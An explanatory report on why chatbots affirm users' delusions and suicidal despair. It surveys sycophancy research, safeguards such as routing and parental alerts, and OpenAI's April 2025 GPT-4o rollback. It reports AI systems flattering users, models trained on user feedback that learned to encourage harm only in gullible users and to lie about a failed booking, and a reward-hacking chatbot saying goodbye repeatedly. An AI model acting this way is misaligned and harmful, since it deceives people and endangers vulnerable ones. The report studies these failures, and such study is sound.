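# Chatbot mental-health safeguards and the causes of validation failures

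## What validation failures are and what companies did about them in 2025

Chatbots are computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Others include Anthropic's Claude and Character.AI, a service on which users talk with invented characters. People use chatbots to search, write and code, and many now also discuss personal problems with them. OpenAI had seen much less of this personal use a year earlier, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Some users are psychotic, manic or thinking of suicide, and chatbots have sometimes agreed with them.

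In a validation failure, a chatbot affirms or deepens a user's delusions, hopelessness or suicidal thinking when it should question them or guide the user to help. OpenAI and Character.AI adopted several safeguards against such failures in 2025. These safeguards address different possible causes. Break reminders address long sessions, for example, while retraining addresses what the model learned. Each can help only if the cause it addresses contributes to the failures.

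### Affirming delusions and affirming despair

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that the number plates on his street have begun to spell out messages meant for him. The chatbot replies that he has spotted a pattern most people would miss and offers to help decode the rest. This reply treats a false belief as a discovery and gives him a reason to keep looking for messages. A better reply would tell him that the plates carry no messages, ask how he has been sleeping, and suggest that he talk to a doctor or someone he trusts.

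Suppose a woman who has lost her job writes that her family would be better off without her. The chatbot replies that her pain makes sense and that she is seeing her situation clearly. The sympathy is fine, but telling her she sees clearly endorses the conclusion that puts her in danger. A better reply would keep the sympathy, dispute the conclusion, ask whether she is thinking of suicide and give her a crisis line.

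Sympathy is therefore not in itself a validation failure. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real conversations shared by people who said a chatbot had harmed them. It found that chatbots often responded to suicidal or violent thoughts by acknowledging them, and noted that acknowledging and discussing suicidal thoughts can help. Counting every warm reply as a failure would badly overstate the number of failures.

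The two forms also differ in how easily a system can detect them. Despair often comes with recognisable phrases, while a delusion can look like a story, a joke or a bold idea. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who says, after two nights without sleep, that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play, respond with curiosity and so reinforce it. OpenAI had addressed despair first, training its models since early 2023 to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to respond with supportive language. Only in October 2025 did it announce that it was adding mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models.

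Delusions are nevertheless a large part of the harm people report. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports, 95 first-hand and 90 from someone else. Delusions featured in 102 reports (55%) and suicidal thinking in 11 (6%). These shares depend on which cases reached the researchers, so they don't measure how often each failure happens; people who died by suicide, for example, can't report their own cases.

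### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put agreeing with or pleasing the user ahead of the truth or the user's interest. People most often blame validation failures on it, and some researchers treat the two as one. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns who sought support from chatbots, has a single category for "sycophancy / over-validation". It covers excessive praise, unconditional agreement and constant validation that reinforces a user's stance even when it is based on distorted thinking.

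That works for sorting what users notice, but less well for finding causes, because sycophancy is a tendency across many conversations, while a validation failure is an event in one of them. Overpraising a poor business plan is sycophantic, but it isn't a validation failure. The chatbot that thinks the sleepless driver is joking has misread him, and it may have no particular tendency to please users.

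A chatbot can also be sycophantic without saying anything false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates conversations between a sycophantic chatbot and a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. In a delusional spiral, the user grows steadily more confident of a false belief as the chatbot affirms it. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made spirals rarer but did not end them, because it could still present only the facts that fit the user's suspicion.

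An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user thinks a suspicion is 10% likely to be right, which is odds of 1 to 9. The chatbot then mentions five true facts, each twice as likely to turn up if the suspicion is right as if it is wrong, and leaves out all the facts that point the other way. If the user takes the five for a fair sample, each one doubles the odds, which rise to 32 to 9, or a probability of 78%. The simulation establishes that sycophancy can produce a spiral in a perfectly rational person, but it cannot determine how many real spirals began that way.

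### How a chatbot comes to answer as it does

A developer first trains a language model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well what comes next in a passage. The resulting base model can continue a diary, an argument or a medical leaflet, but it has no particular tendency yet to behave as an assistant, let alone a careful one. A developer could in principle choose the training text with vulnerable users in mind, but none of the safeguards listed below applies at this stage.

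Post-training comes next and teaches the model how to respond. OpenAI says it starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. A reward signal can represent correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec (OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave), or whether users like the answer.

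The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. An approval signal, based on user reactions such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, rewards answers that users like, and a person with a delusion may well like answers that affirm it. Safeguards at this stage can include changing the example answers, adding, removing or reweighting signals, and restoring an earlier version of the model.

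Once training ends, the weights stay fixed while the model is in use. What changes from one answer to the next is the text that the model reads. Before each reply, software puts together several things:

- the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer
- whatever the product has stored about the user as memory
- the conversation so far
- the new message

Of these, the system prompt is the quickest to change. After a GPT-4o update turned out badly in April 2025, OpenAI changed the prompt late on a Sunday night and began replacing the model the next day. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The conversation history is the hardest to manage because much of it consists of the user's own words and it keeps growing. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of its models' safety training may degrade as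 an exchange gets longer. A developer can shorten sessions, train models for long ones, or carry a note about earlier danger into a later chat.

Other software surrounds the model. A router chooses which model answers a message. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, check messages or draft answers for signs of danger. OpenAI uses them to block answers that breach its safety rules, but it found that some content got through, usually because a classifier had rated it as less serious than it was. The last layer is the product's interface, where companies can put hotline numbers, pop-up reminders, age limits and notices to parents. Safeguards in the interface can interrupt the user or bring in another person without changing the model's answer.

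In August 2026, Transluce, an AI research organisation, used simulated users in crisis to test how much these outer layers add. It ran some tests through consumer chatbot apps and others through the interfaces that developers use to reach a model directly. Apart from banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer. This suggests that most of the protection during a conversation comes from post-training. The comparison provides little evidence about safeguards that work outside the conversation, such as a message to a parent.

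### The safeguards by date

- 28 April 2025: OpenAI begins returning ChatGPT to an earlier version of GPT-4o, three days after it finished releasing a more sycophantic one.
- 4 August 2025: ChatGPT starts showing reminders to take a break during long sessions, a change announced in OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025).
- 2 September 2025: OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promises that a router will soon send some conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate text before it answers.
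- 29 September 2025: parents can link their accounts to their teenagers' and receive alerts, under the controls described in OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025).
- 27 October 2025: OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company has retrained GPT-5, by then the default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians.
- 25 November 2025: Character.AI's deadline for ending open-ended chat for users under 18, as reported by Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*.
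- 7 May 2026: adults can name a person for ChatGPT to notify in a crisis, the feature presented in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).
- 14 May 2026: OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, short temporary notes on earlier signs of risk that ChatGPT can consult in a later conversation.

OpenAI promised routing in September, and on 27 October it listed routing among the changes it had already made. Most of the entries are OpenAI's, but other developers acted too. Anthropic, for instance, mentioned classifiers that recognise signs of crisis and training informed by experts in a statement carried by Axios' *Study* (2026).

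The companies made these changes while facing lawsuits. By February 2026, a court had brought together a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT in a single California proceeding. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

### How many users show signs of distress

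The October 2025 announcement also contained OpenAI's estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble in a given week.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the suicide row, the share of users covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

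Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users around the time of the rollback, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and more than a billion by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the shares had stayed the same, which is a big assumption, a billion weekly users would include about 700,000 with possible psychosis or mania and 1.5 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

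OpenAI calls the estimates initial and warns that they may change materially, mainly because the cases are rare. With rare cases, a slight adjustment to the detector can change the published figure a lot. For example, if 700 of a million users (0.07%) show signs of psychosis or mania and a detector catches 80% of them, it flags 560 users correctly. If it also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users, it adds about 1,000 false positives, and the apparent rate is 0.16%, more than twice the true rate. If it wrongly flags only one in ten thousand, the apparent rate drops to 0.07%. These error rates are invented, and OpenAI's post does not give the real ones. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

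The categories also overlap, since one user can show signs of both suicidal intent and attachment. On these figures, the combined total is at most 0.37%, the sum of the three shares, and would be 0.15% if the overlap were complete. OpenAI expects to keep revising its definitions and methods, so a change in later figures may reflect those revisions more than any change in the users.

These estimates do not show whether ChatGPT caused the distress. They are based on signs in conversations, and they count a man who was suicidal before using the app the same as one whose despair a chatbot deepened. OpenAI points out that emotional distress exists in every society, so any product with this many users will have some who are in distress. Showing cause would take a comparison, for example with similar people who do not use chatbots, or with the same people before they began. *International AI Safety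 Report 2026* (2026) says that chatbot use may interact with existing mental health problems, for example by encouraging delusional thinking.

Attachment to ChatGPT is a slightly different case, because nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it. But the figure still cannot be used to separate the effect of the chatbot's manner from the effect of loneliness.

Newer figures of the same kind are hard to find. Commenting on OpenAI's estimates, the technology newsletter Platformer hoped the company would publish updated data within six months or a year. OpenAI's February 2026 update included a new count of weekly users, but neither it nor the company's 14 May 2026 post included new percentages. An outside analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, reported by the medical information service epocrates, found that the share about mental health depends almost entirely on how a mental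 health conversation is defined. Under a strict definition, which required a real, identifiable person seeking help for a psychological problem, the share was 0.21%. That figure is a share of conversations and includes people in no danger, so it can't be used to confirm or correct OpenAI's numbers.

Evidence on how chatbots respond has improved since 2025. Transluce ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 variants of models from several companies. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so multiplying these rates by OpenAI's 0.07% figure would not show how many real people's delusions or mania chatbots have reinforced.

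## How to tell which cause a safeguard addresses

The newest models reinforce delusions less often than GPT-4o did, but the drop doesn't reveal which change produced it. OpenAI alone made several changes between August and October 2025, and any of them could have helped. It is easier to start from a single safeguard and work back to the cause it depends on, using four questions:

1. What must be causing the failures for the safeguard to work? The answer is its presupposed cause. Break reminders, for example, presuppose that long sessions do some of the damage.
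2. At what point in the system does it act? It may change the training, the text the model reads before answering, the choice of model, or the screen around the conversation.
3. Which users does it reach? A control that needs a parent's account does nothing for a teenager whose parents never set one up.
4. Which failures would remain if it worked perfectly? Whatever produces them is a residual cause.

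The last question supposes a safeguard that works perfectly. Real safeguards miss cases, and engineers can often reduce the misses by tuning, but tuning won't remove a cause that the safeguard doesn't address.

### An example: a warning banner

A company might put the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" under every conversation and change nothing else. This assumes that the cause is users trusting the chatbot too much, and that a reminder would make them trust it less. The banner doesn't change the model's answers, because it acts on the screen after they are written. It appears for everyone who opens the app, but only those who still notice it can benefit.

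Suppose every user reads the banner and believes it. The word "mistakes" suggests accidents that could fall either way, but a sycophantic chatbot errs towards the user's own opinion. Consider a user who starts with a suspicion at odds of 1 to 9, as in the earlier example. Because of the banner, she treats each agreeing reply as weak evidence, only 1.5 times as likely if the suspicion is right as if it is wrong. But she doesn't realise that the chatbot would have agreed anyway, so ten such replies still multiply her odds by 1.5^10, or about 58, and bring her to roughly 86%.

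*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* simulates a much stronger warning. Its informed users know exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies, and they try to estimate during the conversation how often this one is sycophantic. They reached 99% confidence in a false claim far less often than unwarned users. But when 10% to 50% of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic, they still did so more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, users could easily spot the flattery, and fewer of them became that confident in the false claim.

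Real people may do worse than the simulated ones. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both later suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

The banner helps even less with despair, because a woman whose chatbot agrees that her family would be better off without her has no fact to look up. It leaves in place everything that causes the chatbot to agree with her. At most, it might reduce delusional spirals among people who still doubt their own idea.

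### Seven candidate causes

| Candidate cause | What to expect if it is at work |
|---|---|
| Reward from user approval | Failures rise when training gives users' ratings more weight, and fall when it gives them less |
| Warm, supportive style learned from text and fine-tuning | Imitating warm examples, with no ratings involved, makes a model agree more with false beliefs |
| Missing or too narrow guidance on the right response | The model answers badly even when the prompt states plainly that the user is manic or suicidal |
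| Failure to recognise distress | The model answers well when the danger is explicit and badly when it resembles a joke or a story |
| Weakening over long conversations and through memory | The same message gets a worse answer late in a conversation, or when the model can draw on stored memories |
| Company targets for use and retention | Companies keep features that bring users back despite warnings about safety |
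| The user's own vulnerability and isolation | With the same chatbot, isolated or ill users come to harm more often than others |

Several of these causes look alike in ordinary use. When a chatbot plays along with the sleepless driver who thinks he is invincible, it may have failed to recognise the mania, or it may lack good guidance on how to respond to it. A tester can tell which by adding a sentence that says he is manic. The problem was recognition if the answer improves, and guidance if the chatbot still plays along. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that GPT-4o had sometimes fallen short in recognising signs of delusion, and it rewrote its guidance in October, so it evidently saw room for improvement in both.

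Some causes also lead to others. A company may choose an approval signal because it wants users to return. Removing the signal would stop its effects for a time, but the company would still have the same goal and might introduce a similar signal in the next training run.

Causes can also act jointly, which makes it hard to say how much of the harm each one accounts for. In a hypothetical set of 100 failures, 50 need both an over-agreeable model and a missed sign of distress, 30 come from over-agreeableness alone, and 20 come from missed signs alone. Eliminating over-agreeableness would prevent 80 failures, and a perfect distress detector would prevent 70. These figures add up to 150 because both include the 50 failures that need both causes. A detector could therefore prevent more than half of the failures even if missed distress were not the main cause. Causes may have acted jointly in April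 2025, when OpenAI combined several changes to GPT-4o that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

### Evidence that warmth brings agreement with it

No 2025 safeguard mainly addressed the chatbot's warm style, although researchers have tested this cause of validation failures more directly than most others. People who want to seem kind often soften bad news or let a mistake pass. A model that learns warmth from human writing might also learn to avoid contradicting users, even if no one rewards it for agreeing.

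Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this on five models, including GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 conversations with people in a warmer tone while preserving the meaning and the facts. Then they fine-tuned each model to imitate the rewritten replies. They used no reward signal at this stage, though all five models had already been through ordinary post-training.

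The questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some versions, the user added a feeling, a remark about the chatbot or their own wrong answer. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
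|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the chatbot | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task, so an increase of 7 percentage points is large. The result for sadness matters most for validation failures, because people in despair tend to write sad messages. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

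Ibrahim and colleagues then looked for other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop in knowledge for the smallest model, and they refused harmful requests about as often. In the most important check, the researchers fine-tuned three of the larger models on the same conversations with "cold" replies, which were direct and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Instructing models to be warm, without fine-tuning them, produced similar but smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy.

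However, being concise and direct might itself improve accuracy, so the comparison with cold replies doesn't show how training on the conversations in their original tone would affect it. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the dataset at nearly ten times the size and fine-tuned three small models on the original replies, on warm ones, or on replies whose tone suited the topic. Training on the original replies hurt performance about as much as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. One model's trivia score fell from 49% to 35% with the original replies and to 44% with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests.

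That is a good reason to doubt that warmth makes small models forget facts, but less reason to doubt that it makes them go along with people. When the researchers switched to training data that matched the tests, most of the factual losses disappeared, but warm training still lowered all three models' scores on an honesty test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. The scores fell from 50% to 27%, from 31% to 22% and from 68% to 55%. With the same prompts and a tone suited to each task, the scores were 42%, 51% and 62%.

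Some of that difference may come from the firm replies in the second set, which trained the models to disagree. The honesty test also has only 125 questions, so the smallest difference, 7 points, is about nine answers.

Their separate sycophancy test could hardly have detected any harm from warmth because the three models had almost no room to get worse. Before any fine-tuning, they gave the non-sycophantic answer only 4% to 6% of the time. Model size also matters because smaller models may be easier to damage with any new data. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned models with about 8 billion weights, while the cold-training check used models with at least 32 billion. Fine-tuning a large model on the untouched replies would help settle the dispute.

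In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined when sycophancy appears in training, using 13 versions of openly available models, from base models to finished assistants. Base models already leaned towards an answer that someone suggested in the prompt, more so if that person was a professor than a stranger known to be unreliable. But they mostly kept a correct answer when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Post-trained models, including those post-trained only to imitate example answers, abandoned correct answers more often.

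In one family of models, caving in to users was most common after that imitation stage, and later training on people's or models' preferences between answers reduced it. In another family, it increased at every stage. So a model can start caving in without being trained on approval ratings. Ratings may still contribute indirectly, since some example answers come from existing models, which may have learned from ratings to please users.

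None of these experiments involved deluded or suicidal users. They show that a model can learn agreement by imitation. The warmth experiments make it plausible that a gentle style contributes to validation failures, but nobody has measured how much.

OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer. In August 2025 it adjusted GPT-5 after complaints that the model felt too formal, and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) introduced a default model that was "warmer by default" and an experimental setting for adjusting its warmth. In January 2026 the company made the default personality more conversational again, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

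In one example from the GPT-5.1 announcement, a user who spilled coffee before a meeting asks whether everyone thought he was an idiot. GPT-5 replies that most people probably didn't. The warmer GPT-5.1 tells him flatly that they didn't, which it cannot verify.

Still, a warm reply can contradict the user. In October 2025, OpenAI published a sample answer to someone who believes aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The answer takes his fear seriously and tells him that no aircraft can do that. If training reliably teaches models to do both, warmth need not remain a cause of validation failures.

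### How far the user's vulnerability explains the failures

Another explanation is that the problem starts with the user, who is ill, sleepless or alone, brings a dangerous idea to the chatbot, and would have found encouragement elsewhere. This explanation has some merit. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* notes that mild delusional experiences are fairly common and that isolation is one factor that can make them clinically serious.

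A user's vulnerability cannot produce a validation failure by itself, because the chatbot still has to give the bad answer. Transluce simulated users in crisis and found that how often chatbots reinforced their delusions or mania varied greatly between models. Vulnerability has more effect on who sends the messages that invite a bad answer, and on how much harm the answer does.

A user can spiral into delusion without already holding a false belief or having a history of mental illness. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* models perfectly rational users who start out undecided. They almost never became confident of the false claim when the chatbot was impartial, but half of them did when it always flattered them and could invent evidence. Torres spiraled with no history of mental illness, though one case can't show how common that is.

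The chat logs suggest that user and chatbot reinforce each other's behavior. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. All 19 logs came from people whose use had gone badly, and there was no comparison group, so we can't tell from them whether loneliness made these users more susceptible. The order of events is also uncertain. Torres cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice, so some of his isolation came after he started using it.

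A safeguard that assumes the user is vulnerable, such as an alert to a relative, may save lives without improving the chatbot's bad answers.

### Two mistaken inferences

The remedy a company chooses doesn't reliably show what caused a failure, because companies also choose remedies that are quick, cheap or easy to announce. OpenAI's first remedy for the April 2025 update, for instance, was a change to the system prompt, although OpenAI traced the fault to training. The absence of a remedy is no more reliable as evidence. OpenAI may have decided to make ChatGPT warmer because users asked for it, so the decision doesn't show that warmth is harmless.

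The other mistake is to treat a fall in bad responses as proof that a safeguard addressed their cause. OpenAI said the new prompt eased much of the problem even though the fault lay elsewhere. OpenAI's October 2025 figures showed 65% to 80% fewer undesired responses, but they followed several changes at once, so they don't identify the cause either. They also use the 15 August version of GPT-5 as the baseline, which OpenAI had just made warmer, so some of the improvement could have come from undoing harm that the warmer style had caused. The internal tests found no rise in sycophancy, which counts against this explanation, but OpenAI's standard safety tests did not yet cover delusions or emotional reliance.

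A fall can even occur when the supposed cause is as strong as ever. Yao and colleagues measure how firmly a model holds an answer by its lead, the logarithm of how many times more probable that answer is than the one the user suggests. The push is the amount by which the user's suggestion shrinks the lead:

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. If the lead is 2, meaning the model assigns its own answer about seven times the probability of the suggested one, a push of 3 makes it switch. If retraining raises the lead to 5 and leaves the push at 3, the model keeps its original answer, even though the user's opinion carries as much weight as before.

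Post-training raised the lead in these models by a factor of about two to twenty. In these tests, the user suggested a wrong option by saying "I think the answer is" followed by that option. When the suggestion came with the question, the post-trained models adopted it for 12% to 52% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly. When it came after the model had answered, they adopted it for 61% to 100%.

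## Reverting the April 2025 GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025 and decided by Sunday to withdraw it. Users were posting examples of absurd flattery. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The example comes from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

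In a screenshot that Fortune described, another user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and GPT-4o called this "incredibly powerful". If the user meant it, the reply was a clear validation failure. OpenAI wrote that the update not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

### How an approval signal can produce sycophancy

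The update changed the model's memory, used fresher data, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are informative because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A signal can lose influence without anyone altering it, because training responds only to the weighted total. Take the man who thinks number plates are sending him messages. One possible reply tells him that they carry no messages and asks how he has been sleeping. Another offers to decode the next plate. With w as the weight on approval, the total reward for each reply is:

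total = (1 − w) × primary score + w × approval score

The scores below are invented.

| Reply | Primary score | Approval score | Total at w = 0.1 | Total at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the belief | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Affirms the belief | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

Raising the weight past w = 0.4 changes the winning reply from the questioning one to the affirming one, even though each signal scores the two replies exactly as it did before.

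A higher total doesn't mean that the model will give that reply every time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of reinforcement learning in which the result also depends on the model's starting point and on how hard the developer optimises:

odds after training = odds before training × e^(β × difference in total reward)

Here β is the strength of optimisation. Suppose β is 10 and the model affirmed the man's belief 20% of the time before this training (odds of 1 to 4). With w = 0.1, the affirming reply trails by 0.30, so its odds fall by a factor of about 20 and it appears roughly 1% of the time. With w = 0.5, it leads by 0.10, so its odds grow by a factor of about 2.7 and it appears 40% of the time. Tripling β would raise that 40% to 83%.

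So the same procedure can train sycophancy out of a model or into it. The result also depends on the starting model, since the procedure has almost nothing to amplify if the model almost never affirms the belief. This is one way causes combine, because training on an approval signal has more to amplify when a model has already learned to give in by imitating example answers.

### What people reward when they rate answers

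All this assumes that people approve of agreement, which they do somewhat. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 labelled how the paired answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers used these labels to fit a statistical model that predicted the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers also had an advantage.

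They also examined the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. This program learns from such choices to score new answers. On 266 misconceptions, it scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually beat the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still won 45% of the time. A blunt "no, the plates carry no messages" would probably score badly with a model like this one, even though it is true.

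Optimising against that preference model had mixed effects. Some forms of sycophancy grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but picking the best-scoring of up to 32 answers from another model reduced two of the three forms measured. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, which fits the later finding by Yao and colleagues that models can start caving in at the imitation stage.

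Shapira and colleagues offer a reason for the mixture. They took factual questions on which the user favoured a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the best-scoring reply from ever more candidates made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. A developer who looks only at the average could therefore miss a large increase in sycophancy on the messages where it matters most.

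More recent work weakens the broad claim that people simply prefer flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) rated how much the answers in three datasets of human choices agreed with the user, and judged whether the user was right. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result. Much of this preference appeared where the user had a valid point and a good assistant ought to agree.

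They also found that when users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, favoured agreement by 23.4 points. Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured it by 3.4 points, and annotators recruited in five countries for a dataset meant to capture diverse values leaned slightly against it.

With thumbs clicks, as with Arena votes, the person who wrote the message also rates the answer. A hired rater can see that number plates don't carry secret messages even when the man who asked about them can't. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings by the author of the prompt produce more sycophantic models for this reason. The Arena figure is consistent with the conjecture but doesn't establish it, because the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also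 didn't train any model on these choices, so we can't infer from the 23-point margin how much sycophancy such training would produce.

### Models trained on users' reactions

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, similar to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, a user told a chatbot acting as a therapist about a temptation, such as drug use or theft, and rewarded it for supporting the temptation. The researchers started with a safety-trained Llama model from Meta, which behaved well in this setting. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging users to act on these temptations.

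They then let only 2% of the users reward bad advice, and wrote backgrounds for those users suggesting they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The other 98% rewarded sound advice. The model learned to tell the groups apart, encouraging harmful behaviour in the 2% and advising everyone else properly. It learned to do this even when the backgrounds didn't describe anyone as gullible.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data, and it made the model look better on the tests. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but not reliably. In a separate task where the chatbot had to book tickets with a broken tool, filtering stopped it from lying that the booking had succeeded,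 but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

The researchers designed the susceptible users to reward harm, so the experiment can't reveal how many real people would do so, but it does show that a very small group would be enough to teach a model harmful behavior. That should worry anyone who trains a chatbot on its users' feedback. By OpenAI's initial estimate, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week.

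*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live experiment with users of the Meta AI chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji, which users gave to about one reply in a thousand. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied only the weight on hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
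|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The odd results in the last column occur because users often react to a friendly goodbye with a heart. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a person who hadn't finished talking. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score through a feature that happens to accompany high scores.

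Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users are most likely to bring up their troubles. But Han and colleagues did not measure agreement with false beliefs, and in one of their examples, where a user was unhappy, the reply more likely to earn a heart offered resources for support. Approval can reward a helpful referral as well as flattery, which is part of why developers want to use it.

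### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the April update and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these versions by giving them to different users and comparing the results. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

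HH also went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it comes across. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant terms. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI's account is milder. OpenAI says some testers felt the model was slightly off, some were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The two versions are hard to reconcile, although a discussion on Slack may not have become a formal finding.

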